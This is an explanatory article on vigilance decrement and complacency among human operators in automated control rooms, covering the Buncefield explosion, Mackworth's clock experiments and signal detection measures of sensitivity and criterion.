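# Vigilance and complacency in quiet, highly automated control rooms

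## What control room operators watch for, and the terms used to measure it

Automatic equipment runs power grids, nuclear reactors, refineries and chemical plants most of the time, day and night. A small crew monitors the plant on screens in a control room and steps in when something happens that the equipment cannot correct. People do this job worse than one would expect. Those who watch for rare events detect fewer of them, or respond more slowly, as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Those who oversee reliable equipment tend to check it less and less, and researchers call this complacency when the checking falls below what the real risk of failure warrants. Either problem can cause a trained operator to miss a growing fault for hours.

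### A quiet shift

The Australian Energy Market Operator runs the grid of eastern and southern Australia from two control rooms, one in New South Wales and one in Queensland, connected by a permanent video link. Each has two operators on shift. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, counted seven screens on each desk and 28 software applications, of which operators use ten to twelve heavily. They also put eye-tracking glasses on two operators for a day in the training room. One scenario reproduced an ordinary hour, with routine checks, minor outages and generator trips. When a power line tripped, one operator spent two and a half minutes investigating the alarm and switched fourteen times among ten windows. The same operator looked at the single-line diagram, a schematic map of the regional network, for about six minutes of the hour, in short glances. Two people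 are a very small sample, and the researchers recorded training sessions because live shifts often lack the intense periods they wanted to study.

American grid control rooms are similar. Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) report in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* that crews have three to five dispatchers, who typically work 12-hour shifts that rotate between days and nights. Besides watching the system, dispatchers answer alarms, assess the grid's reliability, talk to other control centres and write switching orders, the instructions for taking equipment in and out of service, so they have work to do even on a quiet shift. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that nuclear operators monitor and control the plant less well when they have to turn their attention to calling up and arranging screens.

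Control room monitoring may not be a "vigilance" task in the laboratory sense. Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, reported on a field study of two Canadian nuclear plants and concluded that monitoring in normal operation is closer to problem-solving. Operators suppressed meaningless changes on their displays and found ways to make the important readings stand out, rather than sitting and waiting for signals. A follow-up, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, covered eleven operators over about 88 hours in a more automated plant, and its findings suggest that they actively regulated their own workload. Laboratory results therefore do not apply directly to control rooms. But these operators still had plenty to do, and monitoring becomes more like a vigilance task as automation removes the reasons to intervene.

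### How loops, alarms and interlocks divide the work

A control loop does the routine correcting. It consists of a sensor, a controller and something for the controller to move, usually a valve. If the level in a vessel rises above its target, the controller opens the outlet valve a little, and if the level falls, the controller closes it a little. Nobody approves these individual moves. (A few plants now give some of this work to AI controllers, learned systems that adjust the plant directly.)

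*Alarm Management*, a guide from the consultancy exida, explains the industry standards' narrow definition of an alarm. An alarm is a sound or visible sign, directed at the operator, that indicates a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition and requires a timely response. A message that a pump has stopped during normal operation is not an alarm.

An interlock automatically shuts a valve or trips a pump when a measurement crosses a hard limit. Engineers often give it its own sensor so that a fault in the control loop does not disable it too. The closest equivalent on a power grid is a remedial action scheme, which Goodwin and colleagues describe as automated protection that detects abnormal conditions after an event such as the loss of a line, then disconnects customers or cuts back generators.

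Alarm rates vary enormously. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, guidelines from 1999 set a goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes, or fewer than 72 in a 12-hour shift. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found about five per ten minutes in the control rooms it studied. Chemistry World reported that more than 3,700 alarms went off at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in the 12 hours before a fatal fire in 2022, which is about one every twelve seconds. Many alarms require no action. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1983 study in which 7% of alarms led the operator to act.

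The operator has to catch problems that the loops do not correct, the alarms do not flag and the interlocks do not stop, including failures of those systems themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process because the machine controls it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine, although nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. If an alarm system does the watching instead, somebody still has to notice when it fails, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

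### Faults that no alarm reports

Operators easily notice a tripped pump or a broken line because the change is abrupt and an engineer has foreseen it and configured an alarm. They have more trouble noticing faults that nobody foresaw, changes too slow to cross an alarm limit, and sensors that give plausible but wrong readings. Automatic control can make slow faults even harder to notice because it counteracts their effects. Bainbridge noted that this can "camouflage" a failure, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

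*Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (the UK's safety and environmental regulators), describes the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol started to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising while the tank went on filling. Three level alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it had no padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The people who installed and tested the switch did not know that it needed one to work. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:01 and injured more than 40 people.

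For two and a half hours, only a person could have caught the fault, by noticing that the level line stayed flat when it should have been rising. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, enough to raise the level in a tank of that size by about 9% of its capacity every hour. But the supervisors routinely relied on the alarms rather than the readings. Their one screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. They also had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, and may have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

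The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August and staff knew it was unreliable, so misplaced trust is too simple an explanation. Macleod (2025), in *Buncefield*, describes the alarm clock they kept in the control room, set to ring when a tank should be nearly full. They used it for the one pipeline over which they had some control, which was not the one filling Tank 912. The judge who sentenced the defendants spoke of "a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety", using "complacent" in its everyday sense to describe slack organisations. His remark does not establish how often a supervisor checked a gauge, or how often he should have.

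A suitable alarm might have caught the stuck gauge. Software can compare a tank's expected movement with its recorded movement and sound an alarm when the two differ. The Competent Authority wrote that later versions of the gauging system could do this. According to an account from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, however, the system already had this function, but the settings for Tank 912 were apparently wrong that night.

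A similar failure occurred nine months before Buncefield at BP's refinery in Texas City, where liquid in a distillation tower rose for three hours to 15 times its normal level. A faulty level indicator misled the operators and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound, according to US investigators' findings in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. This happened during a start-up rather than a quiet shift, but much as at Buncefield, the operators had a wrong reading, a failed backup alarm and little other information.

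### Two ways to miss a drifting sensor

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, defines vigilance as the ability to hold attention and stay alert to stimuli for long periods. In a control room, that means staying ready for rare and unpredictable signs of trouble. The vigilance decrement is a decline in this ability during a watch, in someone who is trying to pay attention. Norman Mackworth first measured it in the laboratory in the 1940s, using a simulated radar display called the Clock Test.

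Complacency concerns where people look and how often. Andersen and colleagues count failing to check that automation is working as a form of complacency, and add that this is not a problem until the automation fails. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The vigilance decrement can occur without a competing task. Infrequent checking is not complacent in itself. One look per shift may be enough for a gauge that almost never fails and does no harm when it does.

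An invented case shows the difference. A vessel holds 100 cubic metres of solvent when full, with 50 cubic metres an hour flowing through it, and a control loop keeps the level at 50% by adjusting the outlet valve. The level sensor starts to drift, so that its reading falls a further percentage point below the true level each hour. The controller responds by closing the outlet slightly, which keeps the reading at 50% while the true level rises by one cubic metre an hour. The high-level alarm uses the same sensor, so it does not sound. An operator could still detect the fault from two signs. The outflow runs 2% below the inflow, though this is easy to mistake for ordinary metering error. A second, independent gauge on another page of the display shows the true level, so after six hours the two gauges differ by six points.

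The vigilance decrement is the decline in an operator's ability to recognize a problem as her watch goes on. Suppose an operator keeps two gauges on her screen and intends to compare them all night. When fresh, she would notice a six-point gap between them. In the sixth hour, she looks straight at both numbers but misses the gap or dismisses it as noise.

Her colleague is wide awake but busy with other work, and in six years he has never known this level reading to be wrong. He used to open the page with the second gauge every hour. Now he opens it only at the start of the shift, when the gauges still agree, so he misses a gap he would see immediately if he looked. His reduced checking counts as complacency if the risk of drift justified hourly checks.

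A rest break would help her but not him. The plant's log would show one missed fault for each of them, so to tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs to know where each operator looked, from eye tracking or a record of the pages they opened.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers score detection with signal detection theory, in which each judgment an observer makes has one of four outcomes. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a fault when the equipment is healthy is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection. (Engineers also say "false alarm" when a device sounds for no reason, but here it always means a mistake by the observer.) The hit rate is the share of faults that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that the observer wrongly reports as faults.

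A hit rate alone says little, since anyone can score 100% by reporting everything. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, sets out how the theory deals with this. Every look gives the observer some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty equipment gives more on average than healthy equipment, but both vary, and the theory treats them as two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the amount of evidence that the observer demands before reporting. Two formulas recover both quantities from the observed rates:

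d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the observer is cautious, missing a larger share of the faults than the share of healthy cases they wrongly report.

Suppose an operator judges 600 recorded level traces in each half of a test session, 100 with a drifting sensor and 500 without.

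| | Hits | False alarms | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 84 of 100 | 25 of 500 | 0.994 | −1.645 | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| Second half | 69 of 100 | 8 of 500 | 0.496 | −2.144 | 2.64 | 0.82 |

The operator misses nearly twice as many drifts in the second half, 31 against 16, but d′ is unchanged. The operator can tell a drifting trace from a healthy one as well as before, and has only become more reluctant to report. If false alarms had stayed at 25 while hits fell to 69, d′ would have dropped to 2.14, indicating a loss of sensitivity.

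Reluctance is not necessarily a mistake. Gawron gives the formula for the best criterion, with the threshold expressed as a likelihood ratio β, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be under a fault than under normal running:

best β = [P(no signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

In the invented session, healthy traces outnumber faulty ones five to one. If misses and false alarms matter equally, the best β is 5, which corresponds to a c of about 0.61. By that standard, the operator was too ready to report faults in the first half and too reluctant in the second. In a real plant, a miss can do far more harm than a needless phone call to maintenance, which lowers the best criterion.

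Gawron lists several weaknesses in the theory that the psychologist Donald Broadbent pointed out in 1971, including its assumption that an observer can place all the evidence on a single scale. An operator who weighs a valve position against two flow readings and a memory of earlier events may not be doing this. The theory is also hard to apply in practice, because real faults are too few to give a stable hit rate and nobody logs the thousands of times an operator glanced at a healthy gauge and rightly did nothing. Estimates of d′ and c therefore come mostly from laboratories and simulators.

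The formulas also work only if the observer looks at every trace. If the operator in the example performs as in the first half but skips a random fifth of the traces, and the experimenter counts each skipped trace as "no fault", the hit rate falls to 67% and the false alarm rate to 4%. d′ is then 2.20 instead of 2.64, even though the operator is just as able to detect a drifting trace when looking at it. Unless the experimenter also records which traces the operator opened, reduced checking will look like reduced sensitivity.

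## Mackworth's experiments and the conditions that steepen the decline

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for blips that would reveal German submarines. The observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they missed more blips the longer they watched, and that submarines got through to attack Allied ships. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates this request to 1943. The practical question was how long an observer should watch before someone else took over.

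### The clock test

Mackworth designed a task that reproduced the monotony of watching a radar screen and little else. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) summarises his 1948 paper. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand, stepping forward by the same distance once a second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and the person watching had to report this double jump. The longest watches lasted two hours.

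Accounts of the schedule differ. Shalev gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both could be right if all 12 fell within twenty minutes of each half hour. Either way, no more than one step in a hundred was a signal. (A figure copied widely online, 12 signals every 30 seconds, must be a slip. It would make two steps in every five a signal.)

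People became worse at this simple task within half an hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the initial fall drastic, which seems fair given that the observers had nothing else to do and the signal never changed.

### Rest, telephone calls and telling people to try harder

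Mackworth also changed the conditions of the watch. Some people did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and the break restored their performance completely. Others watched the clock for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse at watching the clock overall, but their detections rose sharply when it arrived.

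Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters told the group to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this had no effect.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, summarises Mackworth's findings a little differently. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This seems to conflict with the result for the telephone message, which did urge people to try harder. Perhaps the interruption helped and the encouragement made no difference. Only a comparison with a neutral call could separate the two effects. The danger-zone result fits this explanation, since those people had a warning but no interruption. If this is right, a reminder to stay alert at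 the start of a night shift will do little, but a 3 a.m. call from a neighbouring control centre may help, whatever it is about.

Later experiments support the idea that short interruptions help. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 study by Jenkins, in which people watched a Mackworth-type clock and also pressed buttons when lights flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. In the same year, McCormack found that responses slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again, and longer interruptions helped more.

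The US Army ran a much larger programme at Fort Bliss in Texas. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps, which lit in turn at four lamps a second. The signal was a lamp that failed to light. In one experiment, 20 trainees worked for 90 minutes without a break, while another 20 had ten minutes outside the booth after each of the first two half hours. The group with breaks detected signals at a nearly constant high rate, while the other group's detections dropped markedly and stayed down.

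This experiment used 24 signals an hour, and a repeat with six an hour gave much the same result. The lower rate is closer to that of a control room, but it gave each trainee only nine signals in the session. That is too few for individual scores to mean much, so only the group averages are useful.

Bergum and Lehr found that pairs who shared a booth and could chat about anything except the signals still got worse over time, much like people working alone. Pairs who could also discuss the signals kept performing well, but each of these pairs was scored as a unit. If two people each detect 70% of signals independently, together they will detect 91%, so a pair can do well without either member being more alert. Supervision was also among the most effective conditions tested.

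### How quickly the loss develops

*The vigilance decrement* reproduces curves from three laboratories that Jerison and Pickett compiled in 1963. All three tasks had about 30 signals an hour, and the observers knew where on the display to look. One group started by detecting about 85% of signals and declined to about 75%. The other two started at roughly 67% and 72% and ended slightly above 50%, one after two hours and the other after 80 minutes. Detection therefore fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The starting levels differed by nearly as much, so the choice of task matters about as much as the time on watch.

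Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, looked for a common curve in 37 studies with simple visual signals. The results looked almost random when he plotted them all together, but a pattern emerged once he grouped them by how well people detected signals at the start. On average, detection fell by 10 percentage points, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. *Vigilance and Target Detection* similarly puts the end of the decline at 20 to 35 minutes. On especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

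Teichner wrote that none of the available studies was really acceptable by his original criteria. Participants had too little practice, and many experiments reported one score for each 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the part of the curve where most of the change happens. Few had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so he took the best score from the first half hour of each study as its starting level. He also fitted his curves by eye, so the 15 and 35 minutes are rough figures. Taking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the decline, while averaging over the first half hour understates it because some of the loss has already happened.

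More recent work still finds the early drop. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, accuracy fell mainly between the first and second quarters of the session. But the smooth curve describes groups, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that it rarely fits individuals well. One person may hold steady for an hour and then miss three signals in a row, while another is erratic from the start. The curve therefore can't be used to predict when a particular operator will miss a signal.

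If detection levels off after about half an hour, an operator who did nothing but watch would spend nearly all of a 12-hour shift at the lower level. Real operators have other duties, and each call or conversation may work like one of Jenkins's interruptions. Hancock goes further and argues that the decrement is mostly a laboratory product that arises because an experimenter imposes the watch on people. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree and point to similar declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring, though they also cite a study of mammogram reading that found no such decline. The details of the task seem to matter a great deal.

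### How often something needs judging

The number of events an observer has to judge, including harmless ones, has a large effect on performance. For example, a light might flash five times a minute in one test and 30 times in another, and the signal is a slightly brighter flash. At the faster rate, people detect fewer signals, respond more slowly, and usually show a steeper decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which performance was still worse at the faster rate when signals were added in proportion, so that each flash was equally likely to be a signal at both rates.

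The timing of the flashes also matters. If a flash comes exactly every two seconds, the observer can rest briefly between flashes. Scerbo and colleagues removed these rests by making the intervals irregular, and detection got worse.

In a control room, the events are the things an operator has to check and dismiss, such as alarm messages, updated readings and movements on a trend line. Even the alarm flood at the refinery near Toledo, at about five alarms a minute, was slow by the standards of a vigilance experiment. But the rates are hard to compare, because an alarm can take minutes to investigate, while a flash in the laboratory needs only a glance.

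Trend lines are harder still, because nobody can say how many harmless events a continuously moving line contains. Teichner had the same problem with a version of the clock test in which the hand moved smoothly and the signal was a brief pause, so any count of non-signals was arbitrary. The laboratory results give reason to expect that more nuisance messages and jittery readings will make monitoring worse, but they do not establish how many per minute are safe.

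### Faint signals and brief ones

People detect stronger signals more easily, and their detection of them declines less over time. Corcoran and colleagues tested this in 1977 with pulses of sound. When they abruptly made the sounds louder halfway through the session, people detected more signals for the rest of it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that longer signals are also easier to detect, up to about four seconds.

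Very brief signals can produce much steeper declines than the average of 10 points. Teichner examined data from Baker, who used a clock hand that swept round once a second and paused about once every three minutes. When the pause lasted 0.8 seconds, the decline stayed roughly within the ordinary range, but at the shortest durations the losses were very large. Teichner also found greater losses on other displays that kept the eyes moving or adapting to changes in brightness. He blamed visual fatigue, which is plausible, but he inferred it from differences between studies rather than measuring it.

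In a control room, a brief signal might be a pressure spike that comes and goes between two glances, or a valve that sticks for a moment and frees itself. A drifting sensor, like the one on the invented solvent vessel, gives a faint signal that lasts for hours. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in place. This is one of the more encouraging findings for control rooms, because an operator who overlooks a lasting fault at two o'clock can still notice it at three, if the reading is on a screen that somebody looks at. At Buncefield, the flat level line lasted long enough to be noticed, but its window was hidden behind others.

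An alarm that stays lit until someone acknowledges it keeps a brief event visible. For faint signals, engineers can plot the difference between two readings instead of the readings themselves. The operator then looks for a departure from zero, which is much easier to see than a small gap between two large numbers.

### Not knowing where or when

People detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals come at regular intervals. They do worse when a signal may appear in any of several places. They tend to concentrate on the places where signals are most common, which is sensible but leaves the others poorly monitored. These experiments mostly measure overall performance and provide less evidence on whether uncertainty makes the decline steeper.

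Plant operators face both kinds of uncertainty. Faults occur at unpredictable times and may appear on any of several screens or in a window hidden behind another. Operators are naturally more likely to watch the compressor that trips every month than the tank gauge that has worked reliably for years.

Experiments that gave people more things to watch have produced contradictory results. Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, in sessions that lasted several hours. They found little or no decline, although detection was far from perfect throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* leaves the conflict unresolved. Adams's setup looks more like a control room, and if his result carries over, a crew could be missing a steady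 share of faults throughout a shift without any decline in performance to alert them.

### Comparing a reading with one held in memory

*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* explains the usual distinction between simultaneous and successive tasks. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is on the screen, for example two lines that should be the same length. In a successive task, the observer has to compare what is on the screen with a memory of what normal looks like.

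*The vigilance decrement* describes two experiments from 1979 in which Raja Parasuraman, who later co-wrote the review of complacency, tested the combined effect of memory and event rate. In the first, people listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the simultaneous task, the sounds were bursts of noise, and the signal was a tone inside a burst. In the successive task, the sounds were tones, and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of the sounds at both rates. After practice, listeners rated their confidence about every sound for three 15-minute blocks.

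Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate. Sensitivity (d′) fell only when sounds came at the fast rate and listeners had to compare them with memory.

The simultaneous task also involved picking a tone out of noise, so noise rather than memory might have explained the difference. Parasuraman's second experiment used pairs of lights. In the successive version, both lights dimmed slightly together, and the observer could detect the change only by remembering their usual brightness. In one simultaneous version, one light became dimmer than its neighbour, and in another, a small circle appeared in the middle of one light. Hits fell in all three versions, but sensitivity fell only in the successive one.

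Later evidence is less clear-cut. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity on many kinds of task, including simultaneous ones, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* found that people performed about equally well overall on both types. Practice may also affect the decline. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and performance then stayed stable for the whole session. An experienced operator may similarly recognise a normal valve position without any effort to recall it.

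Screen design often determines which kind of comparison an operator has to make. If two level gauges are side by side, she can see a six-point gap. If the second gauge is on another page, she has to remember the first reading while she opens it. She also has to remember the normal value of a reading unless the screen marks it, for example with a shaded band showing the normal range.

Parasuraman's work gives less reason to expect a loss of sensitivity on a quiet shift. An earlier analysis by Parasuraman and Davies associated that loss with comparisons from memory made at least 24 times a minute. Few operators work at that pace when the plant is running normally. Their work is closer to Parasuraman's slow condition, where hits and false alarms fell together and listeners could still tell the signals apart as well as before.

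## What is lost during a watch: sensitivity, willingness to report, or attention

Hits and false alarms both fell among Parasuraman's listeners, perhaps because they became more reluctant to report or because they spent part of the session thinking about something else. On harder tasks, such as the fast one that relied on memory, people may also lose some of their ability to tell signals from non-signals. Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about which of these losses accounts for the vigilance decrement. The answer matters in a control room because a remedy for one loss may do nothing for the others.

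### The same misses from different causes

The invented operator who judged level traces started by detecting 84% of the drifting sensors and wrongly reporting 5% of the healthy ones. Suppose the hit rate later drops to 69%. What happens to the false alarms depends on the cause:

| Change since the start | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) falls from 2.64 to 1.64 | 69% | 13% |
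| Criterion (c) rises from 0.33 to 0.82 | 69% | 2% |
| The operator lapses on 18% of traces | 69% | 4% |

When sensitivity falls, faulty and healthy traces look more alike, so the operator misses more faults and mistakes more healthy traces for faulty ones. When the criterion rises, hits and false alarms both fall, but false alarms fall by a much larger proportion. During a lapse the operator reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall by the same 18%.

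An experimenter who recorded only hits could not tell these cases apart, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that researchers still rely too much on hit rates, accuracy and simple reaction times. Counting false alarms helps, but lapses are still easily mistaken for lower sensitivity and less willingness to report. In the last row, as in the earlier example of skipped traces, d′ is lower (2.23) and c is higher (0.62), although neither changed on the traces the operator looked at.

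According to *The vigilance decrement*, Jerison and Pickett (1963) emphasised the observer's decision whether to attend to the display at all, starting with where to point the head and eyes. A person can also daydream while looking straight at a screen, so eye tracking will not catch every lapse.

### Two laboratories that disagreed

Before the 1960s, most researchers treated false alarms as guesses and paid them little attention. Donald Broadbent argued against this at a symposium in 1961. He suspected that people became stricter during a watch about what they would report, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same.

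He and Margaret Gregory published supporting experiments in 1963, using both sounds and lights. The criterion rose with time on task and d′ did not fall, but hits did not fall either, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain. In their 1965 experiments, a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. After every flash, people said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Again, d′ showed no sign of falling.

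Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in 1963. Their observers watched a smoothly moving clock hand for a brief pause and gave a response every five seconds. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where reluctance to report cannot explain the decline because observers had to pick the interval that contained the pause. Lapses of attention could still explain it, since an observer who wasn't watching would have to guess.

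Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity falls only when a task demands difficult sensory adjustments. The review describes this as unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found a decline whether the pause that observers watched for was easy or hard to see. The pace and type of display seem more likely to explain the loss. In 1965, Mackworth used brighter flashes as signals and found that d′ fell when the non-signal flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968, she compared a smooth clock with the jumping one that Norman Mackworth had used, and d′ fell only with the smooth one. This fits Teichner's suspicion that displays that keep the eyes moving cause unusual losses.

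Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) supported Broadbent's view. They showed a row of six disks every two seconds, and a row was a signal if one disk was slightly larger than the others. Signals made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall with time, and the criterion rose a little, more so when signals were rare. Averaged over all signal rates, d′ did not change.

By 1977, John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had reviewed several dozen such experiments. He concluded that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion, which accounted for at least part of the decline almost every time. He found that sensitivity was "not very likely" to fall on a typical display, and where it did, it fell by about 20%.

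### The 1995 meta-analysis

See and colleagues (1995) changed that view by pooling 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, which covered 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided the result by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.73, so the average loss was about three quarters as large as that variation. The median was lower, at 0.55, because a few conditions had very large effects. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

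The effect of pace depended on the task. When people compared a sound or light with one held in memory, the predicted loss grew steeply as events came faster, reaching an effect of about 1.0 at the highest rates. For judgments about letters or digits when everything needed was on the screen, it grew from near zero to about 0.5. The predicted loss shrank slightly with faster events for sound or light comparisons that didn't rely on memory and for letter or digit judgments that did.

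An effect of 0.73 is hard to translate into missed faults because it is measured relative to the spread of results in each experiment. The figure also depends on the original studies having measured sensitivity properly, which later critics doubted.

### When false alarms cannot fall any further

Many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but false alarms that start near zero can barely fall. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that a stricter criterion then becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity.

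Suppose an observer detects 84% of faults in the first half of a session and 69% in the second, with no false alarms on the 500 healthy traces in each half. Because d′ cannbe calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, the experimenter substitutes half a false alarm, or 0.1%. d′ then falls from 4.08 to 3.59, which suggests a loss of sensitivity. But a stricter criterion alone could explain the drop in detections if the true false alarm rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 6,000, and 500 traces are too few to detect that change.

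Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 and tested it by having people watch a stream of words and respond to the name of any four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, some of the object names were replaced by lures, the names of animals without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets. People mistake lures for targets fairly often, so there were enough false alarms for a decline to be detectable.

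When the researchers analysed all the words together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more cautious about reporting targets. When the researchers compared only targets with lures, the extra caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. They concluded that the sensitivity losses reported in many standard tasks might be changes in criterion, or willingness to report.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) raised several objections in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. The lures created three kinds of word, but the usual formulas assume two, so the observer might have used two criteria and had three sensitivities. Participants still had to make the effort to read the neutral words, even though the analysis left them out. They also did the 12-minute task online, in whatever place and company they chose.

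Their best point is that too few false alarms distort the measured criterion as well as d′, so a researcher can't dismiss a change in one for that reason and accept a change in the other. They also note that a loss of sensitivity can come with more false alarms, or with fewer, for example if the observer also becomes more cautious. But they accept that the criterion shifts during a watch and may contribute to the decline, so the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests.

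All five critics themselves later addressed the objection about online testing. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory. They got the same results as Thomson's group when they used corrected or "nonparametric" measures of sensitivity. The online setting is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the problem of the three kinds of word remains.

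One way to avoid the problem is to design a task that produces more false alarms. Jerison objected in 1977 that the scarcity of false alarms might be part of what defines a vigilance task, and that forcing people to make more could remove what researchers are trying to study. His objection has some support in control rooms, where real faults are far rarer than the signals in laboratory tasks, which now often make up 10% or 20% of events.

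### An index that moves with the criterion

Some researchers avoided d′ because it assumes two bell curves of equal width. They used an index called A′ ("A-prime"), which supposedly needs no such assumption. It runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. When the hit rate H is at least as high as the false alarm rate F, the formula is:

A′ = ½ + [(H − F)(1 + H − F)] ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

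Suppose an observer's true d′ is 3 throughout a watch, and the only change is that c rises from 0 to 1:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, c = 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0 | 0.964 |
| End, c = 1 | 69.1% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 0.920 |

The observer can tell signals from non-signals exactly as well as before, but A′ has dropped from about 0.96 to 0.92. A researcher who relied on A′ would wrongly report a loss of sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and colleagues used simulations to show that this error occurs at other levels of d′ too, and that A′ also falls when the observer becomes too ready to report.

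Some reported falls in A′ are smaller than this. *The vigilance decrement* gives two examples from a task in which people had to notice that an arrow had moved slightly up or down. A′ fell from about 0.926 to 0.905 in one study, and from about 0.905 to 0.886 in another by the review's own authors. A modest change in criterion could produce either drop. A later study with the same task found the decline only in people who had started with almost no false alarms.

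Some of the effect in the 1995 meta-analysis may therefore be an artefact, but working out how much would require the original data. A safer method in the simulations was to add half a response to each count before calculating sensitivity, which protected the estimate reasonably well when false alarms were scarce.

### Using obvious signals to find lapses

A hit rate and a false alarm rate are not enough to separate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guessing. Researchers can get more information by varying the strength of the signal and plotting the share of "yes" answers against it, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. If the observer becomes stricter, the curve moves sideways, because the observer needs a stronger signal to say "yes". If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep.

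Lapses show up at the top of the curve. Anyone who is paying attention will report a very strong signal, whatever their criterion, so if they miss 5% of the obvious ones, they were probably not attending about 5% of the time. (The exact figure depends on how often they say "yes" by guesswork, which also raises the bottom of the curve.)

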